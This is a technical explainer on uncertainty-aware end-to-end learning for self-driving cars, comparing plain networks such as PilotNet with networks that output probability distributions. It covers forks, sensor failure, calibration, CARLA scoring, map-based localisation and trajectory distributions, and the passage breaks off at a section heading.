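# Uncertainty-aware end-to-end learning for autonomous driving: how it differs from plain end-to-end networks and how it handles sensor failure

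## What is end-to-end driving, and what does a plain network leave out?

In end-to-end driving, a self-driving car uses one trained model to turn sensor data, often together with a map, directly into a steering command or a planned path. The idea dates from the late 1980s. Most such models learn by imitation. Engineers record people or an expert program driving, then adjust the model until its output matches what the driver did in each recorded situation.

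A plain end-to-end network, often called "vanilla" in the literature, produces one command or one path at each moment, with no measure of confidence. An uncertainty-aware network produces a probability distribution over possible commands or paths, an estimate of how poorly its training prepared it for the current input, or both. The two may steer almost identically on a clear road with one lane to follow. They differ when more than one path is reasonable, when the surroundings are unlike anything in the training data, and when a sensor fails.

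### Modular and end-to-end designs

The traditional alternative is a modular pipeline of separately engineered stages. Perception finds lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in the sensor data. Prediction estimates where the moving ones will go. Planning picks a trajectory, the sequence of positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake. Each stage has its own target, so engineers can test it alone and have a decent chance of tracing a bad swerve to the stage that caused it.

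Modular driving systems have problems where the modules connect. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a perception module may keep improving on a detection score that has little to do with good planning, and that the planner receives only the information the interface passes on. If the interface is a list of boxes and lane lines, the planner receives no information about a patch of loose gravel.

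End-to-end training removes that bottleneck by adjusting the whole chain to improve the final driving output. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end if training optimises it for the driving action or plan, whatever its internal structure. UniAD and VAD, two influential planners from 2023, qualify even though they maintain explicit internal representations of lanes and other road users.

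### PilotNet, the plain case

The simplest modern example is PilotNet, which NVIDIA built in 2015 and 2016. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) describes a network that takes the image from one front-facing camera and returns one number, the curvature of the path the car should follow. Curvature, the inverse of the turning radius (1/r), suits this job because it does not depend on a particular car's geometry and passes smoothly through zero when the road is straight, where the radius would be infinite.

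The network is small, with nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable parameters, and it processes 30 frames per second on an in-car computer. For each training image, it computes a curvature ŷ, which the software compares with the curvature y that the human driver chose. Training minimises the mean squared error, the average of (ŷ − y)² over all the images.

A network trained only on good driving has no examples of recovery, so a small error would slowly carry the car off the road. To prevent this, the NVIDIA team added images from two side cameras and artificially shifted and rotated views, and labelled each with a curvature that would bring the car back to its proper position within two seconds.

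Plain end-to-end networks can drive rather well on ordinary roads. PilotNet learned to steer from about 72 hours of recorded driving. On a typical trip through Monmouth County, New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road into another. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 the network produced a trajectory instead of a steering value and averaged about 500 km of highway between human takeovers, still with a single camera and no map.

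### The fork in the road

The squared-error loss has a built-in weakness, and a fork shows it with almost no arithmetic. Suppose the road splits around a concrete divider. In the recordings, half the drivers go right at a curvature of +0.1 per metre (a turn with a 10 m radius), and half go left at −0.1. The camera images are the same in both cases. For a network that outputs a single curvature ŷ, the average squared error is

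½(ŷ − 0.1)² + ½(ŷ + 0.1)² = ŷ² + 0.01

which is smallest at ŷ = 0. That is straight ahead, into the divider, which is the one thing that no driver in the data did. Either of the sensible answers would have an error of 0.02, twice as large, so training pushes the network away from them.

The same problem occurs when the split is uneven. If 70% of drivers go right, the output that minimises squared error is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.04, a gentle right-hand curve that follows neither branch. Training with squared error always pulls the output towards the average of what drivers did, which can be a terrible decision even if every driver chose well.

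A distribution with two peaks can keep both options, one at −0.1 and one at +0.1, with very little probability in between. A single bell curve fitted to the same data would centre on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its width would warn the controller of a problem, but its most probable value would still steer the car into the divider. Designers therefore often use a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several bell curves. *Variational End-to-End Navigation and Localization* (Amini, Rosman and colleagues, 2018) describes a network of this kind trained on real roads. The network produced one peak when following a lane and further peaks at forks, turns and intersections.

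Since about 2018, driving networks have taken route commands such as "go right" as an extra input. A command removes the ambiguity at the fork, but it specifies only the route. At a left turn across oncoming traffic, a driver might still wait, creep forward or go. Guan and colleagues point out that regression to the one recorded choice can penalise valid alternatives and blend them together.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

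The fork is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or real ambiguity in the situation. Recording ten times as many drivers at the same fork would not reduce it, because half of them would still go left. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a network trained only on highways and then shown a dirt track. The network still returns a steering angle as usual. The track may not be ambiguous at all, and a few hours of dirt-track recordings might fix the problem.

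The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not always clear. Aleatoric uncertainty depends on which inputs the network receives, so adding the route as an input removes the uncertainty at the fork. Fog can cause both kinds, because it destroys detail that more training cannot restore and because foggy scenes may be rare in the training set.

The car should respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty. When the distribution is spread out because the road forks, the car should pick a branch and commit to it. On an unfamiliar surface, or with a failing camera, it makes more sense to slow down or hand over to the driver. A distribution over curvature does not cover epistemic uncertainty by itself. The network computes that distribution with the same trained weights, so on an unfamiliar input it may be as wrong as a single number would have been. Estimating epistemic uncertainty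 requires other methods, such as comparing several separately trained models.

### What happens when the camera goes black

A plain network still returns a normal-looking command when its camera image is black, and its output has no way to indicate that the image is unusable. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds fixed constants and passes the result on. An all-black image is a valid grid of numbers, so the layers process it like any other. The last layer might return a curvature of 0.003 per metre, a value that depends on the trained weights and not on the road. As long as the image stays black, a network that works from single frames will return the same value every time, and the controller will steer a steady curve with a radius of about 330 m.

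Bojarski and colleagues compared the activity of PilotNet's first two layers for an image of an unpaved road and an image of a forest with no road. The road's outline showed up clearly in the layers' response to the road image, while the forest image produced mostly noise. Someone looking at those layers could have told that the network had found nothing useful in the forest image, but the steering output gave no sign of this.

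Having the network output probabilities is not enough either. A standard classifier that sorts steering angles into bins gives each bin a probability, but Michelmore and colleagues warn that these probabilities can be high on inputs far from the training data. They come from one fixed set of weights and don't account for the possibility that those weights are wrong.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested the black-camera case on the official version of VAD, replacing every camera image with a blank one. VAD's object-detection score fell from 45.5 to 0 and its map score from 47.0 to 0. But the average distance between its planned trajectories and the human driver's path over three seconds rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m.

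VAD could manage this because it also receives the car's own speed, acceleration and heading, and because 73.9% of the test data consists of driving straight. Carrying on as before is usually close to right. The dependence on speed showed when the researchers fed in half the true value, with the cameras working perfectly, and the average error jumped to 3.19 m. (At a false speed of 100 m/s it reached 208 m.)

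Li and colleagues describe the effect of blank images on planning as minor, and measured by average distance it is. But the plans failed more often in the rare cases where the images mattered. The share that hit another road user rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the share that crossed the edge of the road rose from 2.47% to 3.71%, relative increases of about 64% and 50%.

### Unfamiliar inputs and honest probabilities

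A black image is an extreme example of an out-of-distribution input, one that is unlike the training data. Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the training recordings and has little to do with how hard a human would find the scene. Before a demonstration in Las Vegas in early 2017, NVIDIA's team tuned PilotNet on the demonstration course during an unusual rainy spell, and its driving got worse when the sun came out. When the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the track, the car failed to stay in its lane, and the team had to retrain the network on site. Bojarski and colleagues recall that PilotNet's forerunner DAVE, a small robot car from a US defence research project that began in 2003, tended to drive towards the sun when it was low on the horizon.

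If a network reports probabilities, the next step is to check its calibration, meaning how closely those probabilities match observed frequencies. Events that a calibrated model gives a 90% probability should happen about 90% of the time. For steering, testers can count how often the human's command fell within a given range of the predicted distribution, roughly as Amini and colleagues did. If that distribution is a single bell curve, about 68% of human commands should lie within one standard deviation of the mean. If only 40% do, the network is overconfident.

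Calibration is measured as an average over the test drives. A network can be well calibrated on dry suburban roads but badly overconfident in fog, and the average will not show this unless the test drives included fog.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The blank-image experiment was an open-loop test. In such a test, the model receives recorded sensor data and proposes a plan, which the software compares with what the human driver did. Open-loop tests are inexpensive to run, repeatable, and based on real images. However, the next frame comes from the recording regardless of the plan, so the model's mistakes don't affect its later inputs.

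In a closed-loop test, the model drives, and each action changes what the sensors pick up next. NVIDIA's first PilotNet simulator ran such a test on recorded video, warping each new frame to match where the network's steering would have put the car. Whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator put it back and counted an intervention, which was assumed to take six seconds. Ten interventions in 600 seconds therefore gave 1 − (10 × 6)/600 = 90% autonomy.

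The two kinds of test can rank models differently. In an open-loop test, the car's position always comes from a competent human's driving. In a closed-loop test, a slight steering bias moves the car to one side, which makes the view less familiar and the next command worse, so the errors compound. Open-loop scoring can also penalise a safe path because the human took a different one. In closed-loop simulation, however, the cameras and traffic only approximate real ones.

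In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) compared a network's errors on recordings with its driving on a real road, using 72 kinds of artificial sensor damage, 41 for cameras and 31 for LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). They applied the damage first to recordings and then, in closed-loop tests, to the live sensor streams of a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. The camera-driven system was a PilotNet-style network with a squared-error loss. Some damage that barely changed the network's average error on recordings still led to unstable steering and failures on the road, while other damage that looked serious offline had little visible effect on the driving. The street was 450 m long, with a 30 km/h limit and no intersections, so the results can't show how large this mismatch is in general. They do suggest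 that a low offline error under sensor damage is weak evidence of safety.

### The driving score

Many closed-loop experiments use CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard. Its main measure is the driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* set the penalty factor at 1/(1 + the sum of the infraction coefficients), with coefficients of 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle and 0.40 for running a red light, among others. A car that completes 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores

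80 × 1/(1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 38.1

Older results were scored with a different formula. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* multiplied a separate factor for every infraction, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light, so the same drive would have scored 80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6. Version 2.0 also multiplied its factors. Participants noticed that under this rule, stopping early could earn a higher score than continuing.

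Suppose a car hits another vehicle once in every tenth of the route. With the old factor of 0.60, it scores 20 × 0.6² = 7.2 if it stops after a fifth of the route and 100 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6 if it finishes. Under the new formula, the scores are 8.3 and 12.5, so finishing scores higher. CARLA made the change in March 2025 and advises against comparing scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1.

### Kinds of sensor fault

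A fully black frame is easy to detect, since a few lines of code can check whether every pixel is dark. Most faults are harder to detect, and they differ in how long they last, how much of the input they corrupt, and whether the corrupted data looks wrong.

A brief loss lasts from a single frame to perhaps a second. At 50 km/h, a half-second blackout covers about 7 m of road, or 15 frames at PilotNet's rate. The frames just before the gap are still a fair guide to the road, if the system can use them.

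When a sensor fault persists, the car can't wait for it to clear, so it has to continue with its other sensors or stop. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) tests persistent faults by replaying each CARLA route under three conditions, with the camera, the LiDAR or both corrupted in every frame.

Some faults damage only part of the data. The catalogue that Lambertenghi and colleagues used includes raindrops on the lens, a missing patch of the image and a LiDAR that has lost some of its beams. The harm depends on where the gap falls, since a blocked patch that is harmless over the sky could hide a pedestrian at a crossing.

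Global degradation, such as glare, fog or darkness, affects the whole view and often every camera at once, so comparing neighbouring cameras may not reveal it. *Lost in Fog* (2026) simulates it by applying the same change to the images from all of a driving model's cameras, such as cutting brightness to 40% to mimic a tunnel entrance or dusk, or adding dense artificial fog.

One system of this type already in use on public roads is Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and has separate software for detecting degraded vision. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect the conditions that impaired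 its cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine. The defect remains an allegation. In July 2026, NHTSA was still asking Tesla, in a letter titled *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), how much time passes between the onset of poor visibility, its detection and the alert.

Unlike the other failures, wrong position data can occur while every sensor appears healthy. The network that Amini and colleagues built receives a patch of road map around the car's estimated position. If the satellite positioning is off by a street, the patch is an accurate map of the wrong place, and the only clue is that it doesn't match the camera image. A false speed reading, as in the VAD experiment, causes a similar problem.

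### Plain and uncertainty-aware networks compared

An uncertainty-aware network can be trained with the same loss as a plain one. Michelmore and colleagues trained a PilotNet-style network with ordinary squared error and got an uncertainty estimate by running it 128 times per frame with random units switched off. This took more computation, but a desktop PC kept up with their simulator's average of six frames per second.

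| | Plain network | Uncertainty-aware network |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One command or one trajectory | A distribution over commands or trajectories, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, or both |
| Training loss | Usually squared error against the recorded driver | For a distribution, usually the negative log-probability of what the driver did; some epistemic methods keep squared error |
| Computing cost | One pass per frame | One pass for a distribution; from one to more than a hundred for epistemic uncertainty, depending on the method |
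| What the controller can do with the output | Follow it | Commit to one branch, slow down, give more weight to another sensor or alert the driver |

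## How does a network turn camera images and a map into a distribution over paths?

In 2018, Amini and colleagues at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute built a network small enough to follow from input to output. It takes camera images and a street map and returns a distribution over curvature, whereas PilotNet returned a single value. They also used the network in reverse, to check the position given by the car's satellite positioning. Later networks return a distribution over whole trajectories rather than over one steering value.

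### Cameras and a street map

The test car, a 2015 Toyota Prius V, had three front cameras facing left, straight ahead and right. The network receives all three images at once, which gives it a wider view of a junction, whereas NVIDIA used PilotNet's side cameras only to make extra training examples. Software first crops each image to remove areas irrelevant to steering, such as the sky.

The map comes from OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers maintain. Amini and colleagues drew every road as a white line on a black background, then cut out a square patch based on the car's estimated position and heading. The patch shows where the roads lead, but not lanes, traffic lights or a route. According to MIT News' *Bringing human-like reasoning to driverless car navigation*, maps of this kind cover the entire world in 40 gigabytes, while a detailed LiDAR map of San Francisco alone takes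 about 4,000 gigabytes.

Each camera image passes through its own PilotNet-like stack of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns such as edges and lane markings. The map patch has a separate, shorter stack, both because a line drawing contains little detail and because deep convolutional stacks tend to lose information about exactly where a pattern is. That loss does little harm when the pattern is a lane marking, but on the map it matters a great deal whether a junction is 10 m or 40 m ahead.

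The network joins the camera and map features into one list of numbers. A few fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, then reduce the list to the parameters of a probability distribution.

### Three bell curves over curvature

The distribution is a Gaussian mixture with three components. Each component has a weight φ, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, so nine numbers describe the whole curve. The probability density of a curvature y is

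p(y) = φ₁ N(y; μ₁, σ₁²) + φ₂ N(y; μ₂, σ₂²) + φ₃ N(y; μ₃, σ₃²)

where N is the ordinary bell curve and the weights add up to 1. Amini and colleagues chose three components because that number covered most driving situations in practice. At a crossroads the peaks can stand for left, straight on and right. A junction with five exits would have to squeeze several of them into one peak.

The design grew out of a master's thesis by the same lead researcher, *Robust end-to-end learning for autonomous vehicles* (Amini, 2018), which treated each peak as a manoeuvre open to the car and the peak's width as a bound on safe steering values. Treating the width as a safety bound is optimistic, because the network learns it from how much human drivers' steering varied. The width therefore describes usual steering, which is safe only if the drivers left themselves enough room.

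A distribution with three peaks doesn't determine which way the car should go, so the network has a second branch that receives another copy of the map with the planned route drawn in red. This branch combines the routed map with the features that the rest of the network has already computed and returns one curvature. The combined system therefore contains something close to a plain network that follows a route, as well as the distribution over all the paths the road layout allows.

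Drawing the route on a map gives the network more information than most current planners receive. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that today's benchmarks mainly supply short commands such as "turn left", which leave the driver's intention ambiguous, and argues for navigation paths and turn-by-turn instructions instead. When two left turns are close together, for example, a red line on the map shows which one is meant. Planners may also respond weakly to the command they get. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes this to the common practice of adding the command to the other features describing the car's state.

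### What the training loss rewards

The training target is the curvature that the human driver followed. The researchers computed it by dividing the car's yaw rate (how fast it rotates) by its speed. A car that rotates at 0.5 radians per second while moving at 5 m/s follows a curvature of 0.1 per metre.

For each training example, the loss is a sum of four terms:

−log p(y) + (√φ₁ + √φ₂ + √φ₃)² + Σᵢ (log σᵢ − c)² + (ŷ − y)²

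The first term is the negative log-likelihood, which is small when the mixture gives a high density to the driver's choice, wherever its peaks are. At the fork from the previous section, the branches are at ±0.1 per metre. A single bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives either choice a density of 2.4, for a loss of −0.88. Two equally weighted peaks with a standard deviation of 0.01, one on each branch, give a density of 19.9 and a loss of −2.99. The loss can be negative because densities can exceed 1. Training therefore favours two narrow peaks over one broad peak that points at the divider.

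The second term, the L1/2 norm of the weights, discourages components that the network doesn't need. If one component has all the weight, the term equals 1. If two share it equally, the term is (2 × √0.5)² = 2, and for three it is 3. A plain sum of the weights would be useless as a penalty because it always equals 1. At the fork, the extra peak adds 1 to the penalty but improves the log-likelihood by 2.1, so keeping it lowers the loss. On a straight road, an extra peak would not improve the log-likelihood, so training pushes its weight towards zero.

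The third term keeps the components from becoming too narrow or too wide. Without it, the network could place a component exactly on one memorised example and shrink σ towards zero, sending the density towards infinity and the loss towards minus infinity. The constant c sets a preferred width on a logarithmic scale, so a component with twice the preferred width gets the same penalty as one with half the preferred width.

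The last term is the squared error and applies only to ŷ, the output of the route branch. Squared error is less harmful there because the red line removes the ambiguity at the fork.

Before drawing any routes, the researchers used a map-matching algorithm to find out which roads the driver had taken. The algorithm converts a noisy series of satellite positions into the most plausible sequence of road segments. They split drives that crossed their own path into shorter pieces, because a red line that passes through the same junction twice doesn't show which way to turn.

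### The road tests

Training used 25 km of suburban driving, and testing used entirely separate roads and intersections. On the test roads, the density the network assigned to the human's steering fell before intersections, as it should in a good model. The total area under the density curve is always 1, so when three equally likely turns share it, each peak is a third as high as a single peak of the same width. Because this happens at every ordinary crossroads, a low or spread-out density is a poor warning signal by itself.

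The network also produced a plausible distribution at a roundabout, though this is only one example. Amini and colleagues say roundabouts were never part of the training data, but their description of the training roads mentions them, so the claim may apply only to that roundabout's layout.

The researchers tested the navigation system live on the Prius, which drove about 1 km of unfamiliar test track with nine intersections. The network ran at 15 Hz, so at 10 m/s the car received a new steering command every 67 cm. MIT News describes the site as a forested area reserved for autonomous-vehicle tests, quite unlike the suburban streets of the training drives. The drive shows that the method can work on a real car with a simple map, but 1 km is far too short to measure how often it fails.

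### Using Bayes' rule to check the car's position

The map patch depends on where the car is thought to be, so the steering distribution does too. Bayes' rule turns this dependence around. Let x be a candidate pose, meaning a position and heading, and let P(x) be its probability before the check. If the car is following a curvature y, the updated probability of the pose is

P(x | y) = p(y | x) P(x) / Σ p(y | x′) P(x′)

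where p(y | x) is the mixture density that the network returns for the current camera images and the map patch at x. The sum runs over all the candidate poses and makes the results add up to 1. Poses gain probability if their map patch makes the observed steering likely and lose it otherwise.

Suppose the car is equally likely to be at a crossroads or on a straight road one street away. Given the map patch for the crossroads, the network assigns a weight of 0.4 to going straight and 0.3 to each turn, with the turns at curvatures of ±0.08 per metre. Given the patch for the straight road, it predicts a single peak at zero curvature. All the peaks have a standard deviation of 0.02. If the car then turns right at a curvature of 0.08, the density is about 6.0 for the crossroads and 0.007 for the straight road, so the probability of the crossroads rises from 50% to 99.9%. If the car goes straight,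 the densities are 8.0 and 19.9, and the probability of the straight road rises only to 71%. Turning is much stronger evidence because it is very unlikely anywhere the map shows no turn.

The steering value has to come from outside the network. Amini and colleagues write the calculation as an average over sampled steering values. If those samples came from the network's own prediction, averaged over all the candidate poses, the denominator would cancel and the updated probabilities would equal the original ones, so the check would add no information. They describe their experiment as localising the car from observed driving directions, which avoids this problem.

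The experiment started with the recorded satellite position and an assumed error around it, then measured whether the update narrowed the range of likely poses. The heading estimate improved almost everywhere, including on straight roads, where a wrong heading makes the road on the map point in the wrong direction. The position estimate improved mainly near junctions and bends. On a long straight road, the map patch looks the same at every point, so the camera view and steering can't show how far along the road the car is.

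The update reduced uncertainty most in roughly the last 20 m before an intersection, while the junction was still in view. The average reduction there was 0.31 nats (a nat is a unit of entropy based on natural logarithms), which shrinks the effective range of possibilities to e^−0.31, or about 73%, of what it was. For heading, the update cut an initial standard deviation of 0.8 radians (about 45 degrees) to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees), which is still far too much to steer by. On average the update helped near intersections at every level of initial uncertainty, but the gains from a single moment of driving are modest, so a working system would have to add them up over many junctions.

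### Noticing a gross position error

In the other localisation test, the network had no starting position. Amini and colleagues took camera images from five places on the test roads and paired each with all five map patches, making 25 combinations. For every image, the correct patch received the highest probability. Most of the near misses are easy to explain. An image from a place with turns on both sides also scored well with another map that had a left and a right turn ahead. Another image, from a road with a large driveway on the left, partly matched a map with a left turn.

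If the GPS places the car on the wrong street, the same comparison could expose the error, because the patch for the reported position would fit the images worse than a patch from somewhere else. The method might therefore guard against sensor faults in which every device appears to be working. MIT News gives the example of a car on a straight road whose GPS indicates a right turn, and reports that the car would keep going straight or stop.

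The published tests don't go that far, because they cover only five hand-picked places and most streets have many look-alikes. The network also learned from images and map patches that belonged together, so a mismatched pair is unlike the training data, and the network isn't guaranteed to give it a low density. Amini and colleagues listed live use on the car as future work, although MIT News describes the matching as running continuously while the car drives. The figures for the check therefore come from recorded drives.

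More recent systems skip the steering step and match the image to the map directly. *AutoCompass* (Tirado-Garín, Paul and colleagues, 2026) starts from one camera image and an OpenStreetMap tile 128 m on each side. Its network converts the image into a bird's-eye view, a top-down grid of features, and compares it with the map at many candidate poses (combinations of position and rotation). The network scores each pose and converts the scores into a probability distribution over the poses. The most probable pose is the estimate.

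This kind of matching works even if the satellite signal is blocked or jammed. Training is difficult because the position labels come largely from satellite receivers and can be off by several metres. AutoCompass therefore rewards the network for placing probability anywhere within a square around the reported position, up to 20 m in each direction, and needs no heading labels. A network trained this way on raw GPS labels located images more accurately than earlier networks trained on poses assumed to be exact. Unlike with the 2018 check, a junction can provide strong evidence without the car having to turn.

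### What a distribution over curvature leaves out

Each output of the 2018 network applies to one instant. To draw a path, the researchers extended the curvature into an arc across the camera image, as if the driver held the steering wheel still. Many ordinary manoeuvres don't fit a single arc, such as a lane change, which bends one way and then the other. A driver waiting for a gap in traffic may not steer at all. The output also doesn't include speed, so it doesn't show whether the car will stop behind a parked van or drive into it.

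The spread of the distribution mostly reflects the choice of roads, so it can't serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Amini told MIT News that "in the real world, sensors do fail", but the experiments tested only errors in position. So it is unknown whether losing a camera would widen the three peaks, leave them unchanged or shift them to nonsensical values.

### From one curvature to a whole trajectory

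A distribution over trajectories has to cover many numbers at once. Four seconds of driving at ten positions per second is 40 positions, or 80 coordinates. Predicting a separate bell curve for each position would be simple, but positions drawn independently might not form a coherent path. At a fork, they could put the car on the left branch at one moment and on the right branch a tenth of a second later.

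An autoregressive model avoids this by making every position depend on the ones before it. The density of a trajectory s₁, s₂, …, s_T is a product:

q(s₁, …, s_T | scene) = q(s₁ | scene) × q(s₂ | s₁, scene) × … × q(s_T | s₁, …, s_T₋₁, scene)

Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, applied this to simulated driving. Each factor in their model is a two-dimensional bell curve over the car's next position on the ground. To generate a trajectory, the computer repeats one step 40 times, at intervals of a tenth of a second:

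s_t = 2s_t₋₁ − s_t₋₂ + m_t + σ_t z_t

The first two terms extend the path at the car's current velocity. If the car was at 10 m and then at 11 m, they give 12 m. The network outputs m_t, a correction for braking or turning, and σ_t, the spread at that step, while z_t is random noise. It computes both outputs from the earlier positions, a grid of LiDAR measurements and the state of the traffic light. The simulator supplied the exact state of the light and the car's exact past positions, so the test did not cover errors in either.

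A chain of single bell curves can represent a fork because each step depends on random choices made earlier. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) explain this in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, where they use the same kind of density.

In a two-step example, the car's sideways position at the first step follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The bell curve for the second step has the same standard deviation, but its centre is 1.5 m to the left if the car has drifted slightly left, and 1.5 m to the right if it has drifted right. The sampled trajectories form two groups with few in between, even though each bell curve has only one peak.

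The network also assigns a low density to plans that go down the middle. In the recordings, some drivers who were still exactly in the centre after the first step then went left and others went right, so the network learns a wide curve for the second step from that point, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 m. A plan that stays in the centre has a density of 1.99 × 0.27 = 0.53. A plan that drifts 0.2 m and then continues to that side has a density of 1.21 × 1.99 = 2.41, more than four times as high.

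Because the model can score any trajectory, the car's goal can be added after training. The planner searches for the trajectory with the highest total of two scores:

log q(trajectory | scene) + log p(goal | trajectory)

The first score measures how much the plan resembles expert driving, and the second how well it reaches the goal. Rhinehart and colleagues could add potholes for the planner to avoid, although the training data contained none. When they placed goal points on the wrong side of the road, the car still headed towards them but stayed on its own side, because the model had learned from expert data to assign very low density to driving against traffic. The route branch of the 2018 curvature network has no comparable score to weigh against its red route line. Filos and colleagues later compared the scores from an ensemble of these densities to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

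### Putting a width on every future point

A simpler approach is to predict one trajectory and estimate how far off each point may be. The network in *VTGNet* (Cai, Sun and colleagues, 2020) takes 12 camera frames from the last 1.5 seconds, along with the car's positions and speeds over that time, and returns 22 points covering the next 3 seconds. Each point consists of two coordinates and a speed, and the network predicts a separate variance for each value.

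For an error e and a predicted variance σ², the training loss is

e² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

If the network is off by 1 m and predicts a standard deviation σ of 0.5 m, the loss is 1.31. It falls to 0.50 if σ is 1 m and rises again to 0.82 at 2 m. The loss is always lowest when σ equals the size of the error. Since the error isn't known in advance, the network learns to output the typical error for similar scenes. Adding the variance also made the predicted trajectories more accurate, perhaps in part because dividing by σ² reduces the influence of training examples that nobody could predict well.

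VTGNet predicts a single bell curve for each value, so it can't represent both branches of a fork. A command chooses the branch by activating one of three sub-networks, for turning left, turning right or keeping straight. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't work at intersections with more than one possible turn in the same direction.

The training data covered 61.5 km of driving in Oxford, in conditions ranging from sun to snow and night, but included no images that combined rain and darkness. When the network was tested on such images, its estimated uncertainty became extremely large in some cases where raindrops and glare had badly corrupted the view. In others, the plan still looked reasonable and the uncertainty was higher than usual. These are selected examples, but they suggest that a variance learned from ordinary driving can increase when an image is corrupted.

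The researchers then retrained VTGNet on simulated driving and ran closed-loop tests in CARLA, giving the steering a random jerk every five seconds. In traffic, the car completed 75% of its routes in the training town. On a motorcycle, which wasn't in the training data, VTGNet completed 40%, compared with 13% for a network that output steering and throttle directly. A trajectory is easier to transfer to another vehicle because a separate controller converts it into steering.

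VTGNet's uncertainty was high in about 80% of its failures. In some of the others, the network was wrong but its uncertainty was low, and in one case the car ran into the vehicle ahead without slowing down. The 80% figure covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often uncertainty would also be high during normal driving. An alarm based on uncertainty would be of little use if it also sounded throughout normal drives.

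A related network from the same Hong Kong laboratory uses its variance to decide how closely to follow the plan. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic End-to-End Vehicle Navigation in Complex Dynamic Environments with Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, combined camera, LiDAR and radar data in a model called PMP-net. It extends the Gaussian mixture to the speeds and yaw angles of the next 3 seconds, and it also produces a direct control command, a₁. A controller derives a second command, a₂, from the means of the planned distribution. The car carries out a weighted average:

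a = (1 − λ) a₁ + λ a₂, with λ = exp(−c₁ × max(0, total variance − c₂))

While the total variance along the next stretch of the plan stays below the threshold c₂, λ equals 1 and the car follows the plan. Above c₂, the weight shifts smoothly to the direct command. Uncertainty therefore affects how the car is controlled, but the fallback isn't independent of the plan. Both commands come from the same sensor features, so a failed camera would affect both.

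PMP-net completed 83% of its simulated routes in dense traffic in an unfamiliar town with new weather, while the best of three camera-based alternatives completed 16%. PMP-net also had LiDAR and radar, so the comparison doesn't show how much the distribution helped.

### Trajectory distributions since 2025

*Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* (Zhao, Ban and colleagues, 2025) sorts current probabilistic planners into several families. Some assign probabilities to a fixed list of complete trajectories, which the designers compile by grouping recorded drives. This is quick, but the car can only choose a path on the list. Diffusion planners start with a noisy trajectory and remove the noise in steps, which produces realistic paths but no explicit probability for each one.

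Their own planner is autoregressive, like the 2018 density, but it replaces the bell curves with a table. At each step, the network gives a probability to every combination of acceleration and yaw rate in a fixed set. A simple model of the car's motion then uses the chosen combination to calculate the next position. The table can have as many peaks as necessary, and the motion model ensures that the car can physically follow the path. The planner's weakness is that even a position three seconds ahead depends on current sensor data, so the researchers added a module that re-expresses the current scene from the car's predicted later viewpoint.

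On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores plans for safety and progress on recorded scenes, this planner reached 89.8 out of 100. UniAD, which predicts a single trajectory by regression, scored 83.4. VADv2, which chooses from a list of 8,192 trajectories, scored 80.9, so having a distribution doesn't by itself lead to better plans.

Some recent planners still use a Gaussian mixture, but in a different place. In *MeanFuser* (2026), it replaces the fixed list and supplies the random noise that a generative planner turns into trajectories in a single step. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) describes another one-step planner that starts from a Gaussian mixture. The components corresponded to roads at a junction in 2018, but they no longer do. In one MeanFuser test scene, they ranged from cautious to aggressive driving, with the planned speed rising from 3.45 m/s for components with low means to 9.11 m/s for those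 with high means.

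## How can a network estimate what it does not know?

The spread of a predicted distribution describes how human driving varied in the training recordings, so epistemic uncertainty needs a separate estimate. Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles run several versions of a network and measure how far their answers differ. Evidential regression trains a single network to output the amount of evidence behind its answer. Novelty detection checks whether the camera image resembles the training images.

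The worked examples below give curvature per kilometre, so a value of 10 is a turn with a radius of 100 m.

### Why a predicted variance can stay low

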